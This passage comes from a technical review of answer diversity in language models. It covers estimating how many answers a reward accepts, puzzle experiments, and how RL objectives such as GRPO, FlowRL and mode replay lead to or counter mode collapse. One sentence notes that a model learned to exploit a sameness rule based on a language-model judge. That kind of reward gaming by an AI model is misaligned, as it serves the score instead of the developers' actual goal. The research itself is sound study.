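The PantryPlan figures allow a rough test of statistical extrapolation. If each doubling of the sample adds 0.65 lunches, as the last one did, a sample of 512 should contain on average about 0.9 singletons and half as many doubletons. The Good–Turing estimate would put the chance of a new lunch on the next draw at about 0.2%, which fits the slow growth. Chao1 would add roughly one lunch to the six or so already seen, although about ten were missing. At 0.65 lunches per doubling, finding them all by sampling would take around 16 more doublings, or over 30 million draws.

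On the hardest Python level, the same calculation gives a Chao1 estimate of about 1.4 lists, while the true average is 355. This is consistent with the earlier section on unseen answers. Extrapolation can forecast the next few hundred draws well and still be wrong about the total by a factor of 250.

Inverse-probability weighting would probably have failed in a different way. Suppose 300 of the 355 lists each had a probability of one in a million. In 86% of samples of 512 draws, none of those lists would appear, and the estimate would leave out all 300. A sample that included one of them would give an estimate of about 2,000. The method is right on average, but no single sample would give an estimate close to 355.

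Splitting the same number of draws between two models helped a little. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one model with four answers from each of two models, for all 21 pairs of the seven models. The mixed sets had 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct modes than the average of the two single-model sets, and for ten pairs the mixed set had more than either single-model set. The gain is small compared with the number of modes still missing.

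### Answers a model can produce but rarely does

An accepted answer may be missing from a sample because the model can't work it out, or because the model can but nearly always writes something else. The sample looks the same in both cases. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, distinguished the two cases by changing the problem so that only the missing answer was correct.

In their symbolic puzzles, five items go into five slots, and a list of facts rules out some of the placements. In one puzzle, the facts leave these options:

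| Item | Possible slots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 3 |

Putting item 1 in slot 1 forces item 2 into slot 5, item 3 into slot 2 and item 5 into slot 3. The only other arrangement has item 1 in slot 3. If a model always gives the arrangement with item 1 in slot 1, we can add the fact "item 1 is in slot 3", which Hou and Tang call a cue, and ask again. A model that could not work out the other arrangement would then fail.

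They tested six open-weight models with 1.7 to 117 billion parameters on 72 of these puzzles, which had two, four or six solutions. They also used 48 logic-grid puzzles in ordinary language, removing clues until each had two to four solutions. Each model answered each puzzle 32 times without cues. On the six-solution puzzles, the most common answer made up 54% to 73% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% if the model had chosen evenly.

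On the six-solution puzzles, only 4% to 10% of ordinary requests to the three most closely studied models produced the solutions that a simple search would reach last. With a cue, the same models gave the requested solution 95% to 100% of the time, whichever solution it was, and the other three models did so at least 99% of the time. On the logic grids, cued requests succeeded 77% to 100% of the time.

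This evidence is weaker because a cue also makes the puzzle easier. In the six-solution puzzles, half of the targets needed two or three added facts, each of which fixed the position of an item. Success with a cue shows that a model can reach an answer with help, just as the trained model in an earlier section could finish a calculation it never started on its own.

### Changing the order of the puzzle

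The stronger evidence comes from changes that added no facts. Hou and Tang suspected that the models behaved like a search that tries options in order and stops at the first complete solution. In the puzzle above, such a search reaches one arrangement if it tries item 1 in slot 1 before slot 3, and the other if the slots are listed in reverse. They fixed their predictions before running new puzzles. Where two search orders predicted different answers, starting with the item that has the fewest options matched more of the models' answers than taking the items in name order, by 26 to 45 percentage points across the six models.

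If listing order determines the common answer, shuffling the puzzle before each request should produce more variety. The results for the six-solution puzzles show that it does (the effective numbers are slightly low because they come from only 32 answers):

| Model | Solutions seen in 32 answers, original order | Effective number | Solutions seen, shuffled | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
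| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The same model could therefore find almost all of the missing solutions on a puzzle of the same difficulty. The share of valid answers hardly changed. The effective number would badly underestimate the total, since the table shows it at less than half the total of six for all three models in the original order.

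Asking the models to choose a solution at random changed the effective number of solutions, averaged over all 72 puzzles, by less than 0.25 in either direction. That makes sense if the models still work through the options in the listed order and stop at the first solution.

Shuffling the options and constraints in a prompt is easy and requires no knowledge of the answers. If it reveals new accepted answers, the original sample undercounted them. If it reveals none, the answer set may be small, or the order in which the model considers answers may not come from the text. In Hou and Tang's calendar problems, five of the six models tended to give the earliest possible meeting time, and shuffling the prompt did not broaden their answers. Giving the candidate times in a random order did, but the share of valid answers may have fallen by more than the permitted five points in four of the models.

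### Different models share the same common answer

Two models had the same most common answer on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles, depending on the pair, compared with about 30% by chance. On the logic grids, the range was 66% to 95%, compared with 39% by chance.

This helps explain why mixing two models gains so little, and it undermines the previous section's estimate, which multiplies two searches' counts and divides by their overlap. If two models each give only the same single solution to a six-solution puzzle, the estimate is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, so agreement between models is poor evidence that no other accepted answers exist.

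### When the model can see its earlier answers

HypoSpace tests a search in which the model is given its previous proposals. In each problem, the model gets some observations and proposes an explanation, and a program lists every valid one. In one task, the model gets a top-down view of a grid of blocks and proposes a height for each stack. If three squares are occupied and stacks can be up to three blocks high, there are 3³ = 27 valid structures. The other tasks involve cause-and-effect diagrams and logical rules for inheriting a trait.

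Chen and colleagues gave each model as many attempts as there were valid explanations, so a perfect score required no mistakes or repeats. On their largest sets, three models gave only valid explanations but did not find all of them:

| Model | Found, of 160 diagrams | Found, of 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 79% |

They describe this as mode collapse. However, 160 independent draws from a policy that used all 160 diagrams equally often would include only 63% of them, because many draws would be repeats. Five of the six results are above 63%, so the models avoided some repeats, though far from all. The scores are also much better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol in ModeBench, where each answer came from a separate request.

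The gap was more serious for the trait rules. In one test, seven models found between 2% and 61% of the valid rules with up to three logical operators, and none with more than three. When Chen and colleagues asked for rules of each length in turn, four models found some of the longer ones, and Grok 4 found the most, at 17%. But three of the seven models found fewer rules in total. They also used the known answer set to decide how many attempts to give each length, which would be impossible for an unknown set.

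A search for accepted answers could do the same without that information by asking for short and long answers separately. Tripling the number of attempts did not reliably help. On the hardest trait problems, the share of rules found rose by 2 points for one model and fell by 1 and 10 points for the other two.

### When people supply the list

No solver can list every way to solve a competition mathematics problem, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used solutions that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website. They sorted the solutions to 80 problems into 217 strategies, counting two solutions as different only if their key steps differed. They then asked four models for several strategies per problem and used two AI coders and human review to match the responses to the list.

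Each of the four models got at least 95% of the problems right when asked for one solution. When asked for several strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 150 of the 217 listed strategies, GPT-5.4 found 130, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 128 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 100. Together, they found 175. They also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human list, mostly in combinatorics and probability.

The human list was therefore a lower bound too. People and models together found 217 + 50 = 267 strategies, and the human list contained 81% of them. Treating the people and the models as two separate searches gives an estimated total of 217 × 225 / 175 = 279, which would mean that both missed 12 strategies. Like other overlap estimates, this one is probably too low, especially because the models may have seen the posted solutions in training.

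Repeating the request helped less each time. On 20 of the problems, the four models together found 144 strategies in the first run, 167 after two runs and 177 after three. The best single model still had found only 39 of the 55 listed strategies for those problems. Someone who saw only the models' answers might conclude from the slowing growth that few strategies remained.

### From puzzles to open-ended tasks

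These problems differ from most open-ended requests in ways that could matter. Nobody has a reason to prefer one valid colouring to another, so a model's answers are no worse if it always gives the same one. Travel plans and stories differ in quality, and a model may repeat an answer because it is better than alternatives that barely pass. Many puzzles can also be solved by trying options in order, which may be why listing order has such a large effect. Hou and Tang did not test open-ended writing, and the calendar results show that even the effect of shuffling doesn't extend to every planning problem.

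Sampled counts are likely to be too low on open-ended tasks as well, because a concentrated policy leaves accepted answers unsampled whether they are colourings or essays. The size of the error is much less predictable. With the same model and sampling method, the known number of modes was about three times the number observed after 512 draws on PantryPlan, and 265 times on the hardest Python level. Multiplying an open-ended count by a correction factor from a puzzle would therefore be little better than guessing.

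Cues are harder to use when the answers are unknown. We can ask for a lunch with fish, and an accepted reply proves that one exists. If the model fails, there may be no acceptable lunch with fish, or the model may not have found it. On PantryPlan, we could use a solver to find out which.

A better check for an open-ended task is a small version of it with formal rules. For a travel planner, we could limit the choice to ten attractions with fixed opening hours and prices, count the valid plans with a solver, and run the same model with similar prompts and sampling settings. If the estimate is four plans when the solver counts 300, the method is unlikely to be reliable on the full task. An estimate close to 300 is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the full task has many more answers for the model to miss.

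## What each training objective does with several accepted answers

Even when a solver proves that a prompt has exactly six accepted answers, the trained policy may give one answer every time, keep all six in their original proportions, or use them equally often. To predict which, we need to know what policy would score best on the training objective and whether training is likely to reach it.

### The best policy under a reference penalty

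The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, so researchers speak of reverse KL when the policy comes first and forward KL when it comes second. The standard objective uses reverse KL:

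$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and taking out a factor of $-\lambda$ gives

$$J(\pi)=-\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $\zeta$, makes it one:

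$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\zeta},\qquad J(\pi)=-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\lambda\ln\zeta.$$

Since $\zeta$ doesn't depend on the policy, $J$ is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, that is, when $\pi=\pi^*$. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore call penalized reward maximization a form of distribution matching, with $\pi^*$ as its target.

For any two answers, $\zeta$ cancels:

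$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives one colouring of the triangle 45% of the time, each of the other five 1% of the time, and a wrong answer the remaining 50%. With a reward of 1 for any correct colouring and $\lambda=0.1$, the target multiplies the probability of all six by about 22,000 relative to the wrong answers. Accuracy rises to 99.995%, but the common colouring is still 45 times as likely as each of the others. Changing the penalty strength would change the accuracy but not that ratio.

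With graded scores, small differences in score can greatly change how likely each answer becomes. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty strength of 0.001 as common. At this penalty strength, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes $e^{100}$ (about $2.7\times10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. Even a scoring error of 0.01 would change the ratio by a factor of 22,000. An extra reward of 0.0038 for each rare colouring would cancel the 45-to-1 advantage.

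The penalty strength therefore works somewhat like the tolerance used in counting. In the earlier travel example, each of 20 details had a slightly worse alternative that scored one point lower. Suppose the reference model picks between the two versions of each detail at random. At a strength of 0.1 points, the target gives the best plan 99.9% of the time. At a strength of 1 point, it gives that plan only 0.2% of the time, and the average plan scores about five points below the best.

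GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty has a different target, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. Answers with the same reward still keep their reference proportions, so reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem.

Training can produce less varied answers than its target distribution would. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model favoured. Unless the model started with an extreme preference, a target that preserves its original proportions can't explain the collapse, so the path that training takes must matter too.

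### The feedback loop during training

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a feedback loop that could produce such a collapse. The analysis strips the problem down to a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let $p_i$ be the policy's probability of outcome $i$, and let $g_i$ be its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. Then

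$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,g_i-p_j\,g_j.$$

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one therefore gains probability faster, and its growing lead speeds it up further. Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially, regardless of the exploration strategy or regularization.

The claim of exponential growth doesn't hold when all accepted answers earn the same reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is the accuracy $a$, so every accepted answer has an advantage of $1-a$ and the equation becomes

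$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(1-a)(p_i-p_j).$$

As accuracy approaches 1, the advantage shrinks toward zero and the loop slows down. Solving the equations shows how far it gets. Suppose two accepted answers start at 30% and 20%, and the policy is wrong the other half of the time. The ratio between them depends on the accuracy reached and on how the wrong answers are spread:

| Accuracy | Ratio with a single wrong answer | Ratio with very many wrong answers |
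|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 82 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 830 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes roughly ten times as long as the last, so the ratio grows at most in proportion to training time. GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards, which speeds everything up, but growth is still not exponential and the ratio at a given accuracy stays the same. In this model, the policy eventually collapses if training never stops. The second column of ratios is probably closer to a language model, which can be wrong in very many ways, and in that column the collapse is already severe at 99% accuracy.

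The claim that regularization makes no difference is also too strong. The derivation above shows that the best policy under a reference penalty has finite ratios, so exact training would converge to that policy. The mathematics does support the milder claim in the table at the end of the paper, that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

Real training uses small samples, so chance can start a collapse even when no answer begins more likely than the others. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a small policy with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start, and no reference penalty. GRPO amplified whichever output happened to be sampled most often, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three. They also point out that recovery becomes unlikely once an answer is rare. With 16 draws per prompt, a colouring with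 a probability of 2% appears in 28% of batches, but one with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6%. When a colouring doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement and usually loses probability to the answers that do.

High accuracy eventually stops most of the direct updates on a prompt. GRPO compares the answers within each group, so a group of 16 correct answers gives no signal. At 99% accuracy, 85% of groups are entirely correct. The policy's answers to that prompt can still change because training on other prompts alters the same network.

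The number of ways to write or reach an answer can also affect which answer training favors. Sinha, Elango and Liu built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up almost always going to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

### What FlowRL's target contains

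In its simplest form, described in the first section, FlowRL's target makes all six colourings equally likely. Zhu and colleagues train toward it by reducing a squared error for each sampled answer:

$$\big(\ln Z(x)+\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\,r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

If the error is zero for every possible answer, then $\pi(y\mid x)=e^{\beta r(x,y)}/Z(x)$, which is the target. The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so a small neural network estimates $Z(x)$ from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.

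The version they use for language models adds the reference model, which changes the target to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

This is the same target as for reward maximization with a reverse-KL penalty of strength $1/\beta$. The paper's setting of $\beta=15$ gives a strength of about 0.067. The six colourings are then no longer equally likely, and a 45-to-1 preference in the reference model stays at 45 to 1. An appendix to the paper shows the equivalence by rewriting the objective as reward plus a reference term plus entropy.

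Two practical changes move the trained policy away from even this target. FlowRL divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, because long chains of reasoning otherwise make training unstable. A zero error then means that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=e^{|y|\,(\beta\hat r-\ln Z)},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so two correct answers keep their original ratio only if they are equally long. The other change is that $\hat r$ is the reward relative to the rest of the group. A correct answer gets about 1 in a group of eight that is half correct, and about 0.4 if seven of the eight are correct. The target therefore shifts as the model improves.

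### Why the normalizer is not a count of modes

In the simplest version, the normalizer could in principle give a count. For the triangle, $Z=6e^{15}+21$, and dividing by $e^{15}$ gives almost exactly six. Adding the reference model removes this information. If the reference model has accuracy $a_{\text{ref}}$, then with rewards of 1 and 0,

$$Z=a_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\beta}+(1-a_{\text{ref}}).$$

A perfectly learned normalizer would therefore measure the reference model's accuracy, and would be the same whether the correct answers fell into one mode or a thousand. Even the simple version counts texts rather than modes.

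The learned value can also be badly wrong without raising the training error. Suppose a policy always gives the same colouring, so that colouring's log-probability is zero. If the network sets $\ln Z$ to 15, the simple version's error is $(15+0-15)^2=0$ on every answer the policy samples. The true normalizer is six times larger, but the samples contain no evidence of this.

### Does FlowRL cover the modes?

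Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a way to cover many modes instead of collapsing onto one. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of each method's 16 responses to competition mathematics problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as the best reward-maximizing method. But the judge rated wrong responses along with correct ones, so some of the variety may have come from different mistakes.

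*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL is still prone to settling on a few modes because it minimizes reverse KL. If the target gives all six colourings equal probability and the policy always gives the first, the reverse KL is $\ln 6\approx1.8$, a modest penalty for missing five of the six. The forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives those five zero probability.

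GX-Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection. A policy flexible enough to represent the target minimizes either divergence only by matching the target exactly, so collapse isn't the best solution under reverse KL. The objection applies better to training, because FlowRL learns from the policy's own samples and can't correct for a mode that never appears in them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. FlowRL and GRPO each collapsed onto one region, and their distances from the target were the same to two significant figures (0.028). The same thing happened on HypoSpace, the benchmark described in the previous section, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model and measured what share of the valid explanations it produced:

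| Training | Cause-and-effect diagrams | Block structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which the next part explains. All three methods used the same settings, which may not have suited FlowRL, and a 4-billion-parameter model is fairly small. The results are still good evidence that training toward a target distribution is not enough to prevent collapse.

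Li and colleagues' DMPO approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers. It assigns every answer in the group a target share that rises with its reward, and adds the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares to the GRPO loss. If four sampled colourings are all correct, each has a target of one quarter. If three of the four are copies of the common colouring, that colouring has a total target of three quarters, because DMPO doesn't group identical answers.

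DMPO also averages log-probabilities over an answer's length, which weakens the correction for long answers. Suppose the group contains three copies of an answer with a probability of 0.9 and one copy of another with a probability of 0.02. If each answer is a single token, the policy's share for the rare answer is 0.7%, far below the target of 25%. If each is 400 tokens long, the share is already 24.8%, so there is almost nothing to correct, even though the common answer is still 45 times as likely under the policy. A small matching loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy has matched the target. When Li and colleagues trained with the matching term alone, solution quality was about the same as with GRPO.

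### Evening out individual answers

Mode-anchored rewards, the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, cancel the reference model's preferences. The method picks an anchor $z$, the accepted answer in the batch that the reference model considers most likely, and gives every other accepted answer the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ cancel, so every accepted answer has the same target probability. For the rare colourings at $\lambda=0.001$, the bonus is the 0.0038 calculated earlier. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned to give both almost equally often in many runs with this change.

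The method needs no rule for when two answers count as the same, but it evens out the probabilities of individual texts. That worked for the two numbers because each had only one written form. On one drug design task, the method raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. A count based on larger structural differences fell from 67 to 59, which is within the variation between runs. The gain seems to have come from more molecules of similar kinds.

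Lochab and colleagues change how much each correct answer contributes to an update. Their objective adds a penalty for any difference between the policy's distribution over correct answers and an equal split. In practice, the method divides GRPO's total reinforcement for the correct answers in a group according to the weights

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)},$$

where $n$ is the number of correct answers and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. Take three copies of the common colouring (probability 0.9) and one rare colouring (0.02). GRPO weights each answer at 0.25. With $\tau=0.5$, the rare one gets 0.59 and each copy of the common one gets about 0.14.

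One argument for the equal split is that it is more robust. If a change in the task rules out one of the six colourings, a policy that always gives that colouring fails every time, whereas an even policy still succeeds five times in six, which is the highest worst-case success rate any policy can have.

Their analysis treats each $y_i$ as a group of solutions with the same strategy, but the weights use the probability of a single text. A rare wording of a common method can therefore get the same boost as a rare method. In their experiments, the average share of distinct equations in correct solutions rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with their method. That measure was one of the five that Lee and colleagues found poor at telling two approaches from three, so the increase doesn't show whether the number of approaches rose.

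An entropy bonus can replace the reference penalty. Its target distribution is proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the bonus. Equally rewarded answers are therefore equally likely, but every wrong answer also keeps some probability. For the triangle at $\eta=0.1$, the 21 wrong assignments have a combined probability of less than 0.02%. If there were $10^{20}$ wrong texts for every correct one, almost every sampled answer would be wrong at the same $\eta$.

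### Evening out modes

Inverse-probability scaling divides each answer's reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In Sinha, Elango and Liu's simplified model, this changes the equation for the ratio to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(r_i-r_j)-(p_i-p_j)\sum_k r_k.$$

When two outcomes have equal rewards, the first term is zero and the second term lowers the probability of the more common outcome until both are equally likely. When the rewards differ, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards.

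Suppose 15 of 16 correct answers are the common colouring and one is rare. The method scales the reward for each common answer to 1.07 and the reward for the rare one to 16. A reward that large can destabilize training, so the method sets a minimum frequency. A minimum of 0.2 lowers the rare answer's reward to 5.

The method is sensitive to group size and minimum frequency. The 43.9% recovery rate for cause-and-effect diagrams came from the best of 15 combinations of these settings. The worst combination reached 17.6%, only slightly above GRPO's 16.0%, so most of the improvement depended on choosing good settings.

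Scaling can only help a mode that appears in the current group. Mode replay, the method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, keeps modes that the policy has stopped producing. The first time a verified mode appears for a training prompt, the method stores that answer. Later updates train the policy on all the stored answers with equal weight, through the loss

$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal B}\frac{\ln\pi(e_c)}{|e_c|},$$

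where $\mathcal B$ is the set of stored modes, $e_c$ is the stored example of mode $c$, and $|e_c|$ is its length. A mode found once therefore gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. The method can't add modes that the policy never finds.

A more general approach treats variety as a response to uncertainty about what people want. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ROSA, which replaces the single reward function with a distribution over several, draws a few answers, and scores each set by its best answer under a randomly chosen reward function.

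Suppose 80% of diners want lentils, the rest want an omelette, and the policy offers two independently drawn lunches. If it suggests lentils with probability $p$, the chance that at least one lunch suits the diner is

$$0.8\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)+0.2\,(1-p^2).$$

This is highest at $p=0.8$, where it is 84%, compared with 80% for a policy that always suggests lentils. If the diners are evenly divided, the best policy suggests each lunch half the time. The developer can therefore control the proportions without rewarding bad lunches for being different. The hard part is specifying the distribution. To make the six colourings equally likely, we could define six reward functions that each accept one colouring, but we would need to know all six colourings to do so.

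### What happened on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of ModeBench's five tasks with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a method that combines objectives for different numbers of attempts. Each of the 15 combinations had five runs. In 14 of them, two correct answers to the same prompt were less likely to differ after training. The largest change was on the Python task, where the model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

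Adding replay to Dr. GRPO and MaxRL improved both accuracy and variety on average across three model families or sizes, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test prompts were not in the replay store, so the models weren't just repeating stored answers. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, MaxRL with replay solved 90% more prompts within eight attempts than Dr. GRPO did, and its effective number of modes was 1.9 times as high.

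Replay prevented only part of the collapse. On the second level of graph colouring, it raised the effective number of answers from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL, but even the easiest colouring prompts have about six accepted answers on average.

Part of the benefit came from giving every mode equal weight. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared equal replay with a version that replayed each mode as often as the policy had found it. On graph colouring, equal replay recovered about 0.6 more modes per prompt. Across all tasks, the two versions were about equally accurate.

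They also compared replay with several other methods, including the one from Lochab and colleagues. Some did well on individual tasks. For instance, GAPO raised the effective number of lunches on PantryPlan to 2.9 times that of ordinary training. But no other method matched replay on both accuracy and variety across the five tasks. However, replay gets an extra training update from up to 16 stored answers per prompt, though it uses no additional sampling.

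Results from varying the strength of the reference penalty fit the theory. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy. On the three tasks where the two methods could be compared, replay was more accurate on average at the same level of variety. The penalty did better on Python and PantryPlan, where the reference model already used many modes. The penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model has, while replay is limited to the modes that training discovers.

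In another test, they removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of eight answers the model had written beforehand still worked. On all five tasks, models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that did. Lochab and colleagues use this kind of robustness to justify an equal split.

### Which methods need a rule of sameness

Only some of these methods have to decide during training whether two answers are the same:

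| Method | What it does with equally rewarded answers | Needs a rule of sameness in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization with a reference penalty | Its target keeps the reference proportions | No |
| FlowRL with the reference model | Its target keeps the reference proportions, apart from effects of length | No |
| DMPO | Gives each sampled answer the same target share | No |
| Mode-anchored rewards | Gives each text the same target probability | No |
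| Uniform-correct optimization | Gives each text the same target probability | No |
| Inverse-probability scaling | Gives each mode the same target probability | Yes |
| Mode replay | Gives each stored mode the same amount of practice | Yes |
| ROSA | Sets proportions through the distribution over reward functions | Yes, if the aim is to balance modes |

With a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, training can even out probability across lunches instead of wordings, but any mistakes in the rule become part of the training signal. If the rule counts one lunch as ten different lunches, inverse-probability scaling will aim to give that lunch ten shares of the probability. A model can also learn to exploit the rule, as happened earlier with the bonus based on a language-model judge.

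Verifier mistakes also matter more when training evens out the modes. In the earlier programming example, 40 of the 58 accepted modes were wrong, but they made up only 0.2% of accepted answers. If the policy in that example were the reference model, the target of penalized reward maximization would keep them at 0.2%. If training instead split answers equally across all 58 modes, 69% of the model's programs would be wrong.

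## Using the estimate to choose between objectives

A developer who has estimated how many answers a reward function accepts still has to choose a training objective. Zhang and colleagues directly linked the number of accepted answers to this choice in their study of moral dilemmas. They had expected distribution matching to do better, but a reward-maximizing method did, so they concluded that alignment tasks do not inherently need methods that preserve variety. Their scores are useful for choosing a training method, but they are weak evidence of how many answers the reward function accepts.

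### The moral reasoning experiment

The prompts came from MoReBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a list of weighted criteria, or rubric, for each dilemma. Its Public part asks what someone should do in a realistic situation. Its Theory part asks the model to reason within a named framework, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

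$$r = \frac{\text{weight of desirable criteria met}}{\text{total desirable weight}} - \frac{\text{weight of undesirable criteria met}}{\text{total undesirable weight}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

GPT-5, the benchmark's usual judge, would have cost too much to run throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on Public and 69% on Theory. If those rates hold for each criterion and the errors are independent, the two judges would agree on all ten criteria of a rubric about 25% of the time on Public and 2% on Theory. Which answers reach the top score may therefore depend heavily on the judge.

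The study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five methods. FlowRL was the only distribution-matching one. The average scores over eight answers were:

| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
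| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column, had mixed results against REINFORCE++, and lost consistently only to DAPO. GRPO and DAPO both maximize expected reward, yet DAPO scores 0.14 to 0.19 higher than GRPO and only 0.06 to 0.12 higher than FlowRL. Much of DAPO's lead must therefore come from something other than the choice between maximizing and matching.

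DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) lists four:

- It raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, so a higher limit mainly helps rare tokens.
- It replaces prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, since these give no training signal.
- It averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, where GRPO averages within each answer first.
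- It penalizes overlong answers.

*UloRL* (2025) lists a fifth change, that DAPO drops the penalty for leaving the reference model. FlowRL's version for language models keeps the reference model in its target, which may have lowered its scores, since the untrained models scored only 0.37 to 0.51. The first change on the list is also meant to encourage exploration, so the winning "reward-maximizing" method includes a way to protect rare options.

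The two parts of the benchmark allow a rough test of the original hypothesis. If having more defensible answers favoured distribution matching, FlowRL should come closer to DAPO on Public, where the prompt leaves the ethical framework open, than on Theory. Instead, it trailed by an average of 0.09 on Public and 0.065 on Theory, though with only two models the difference could easily be chance.

### What the maps and rubrics can tell us

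To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues embedded 500 high-scoring answers per question and plotted them in two dimensions. In all six cases shown, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one. They take this as evidence that good answers are more concentrated in moral reasoning.

The maps don't give a count because they have no rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The mapping method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together and can distort the distances between clusters. The embeddings could also place two answers close together when they discuss the same people and pressures but recommend opposite actions, much as happened with contradictory factual answers in the tests by Hoche and colleagues. Two mathematics solutions could land far apart because of their notation.

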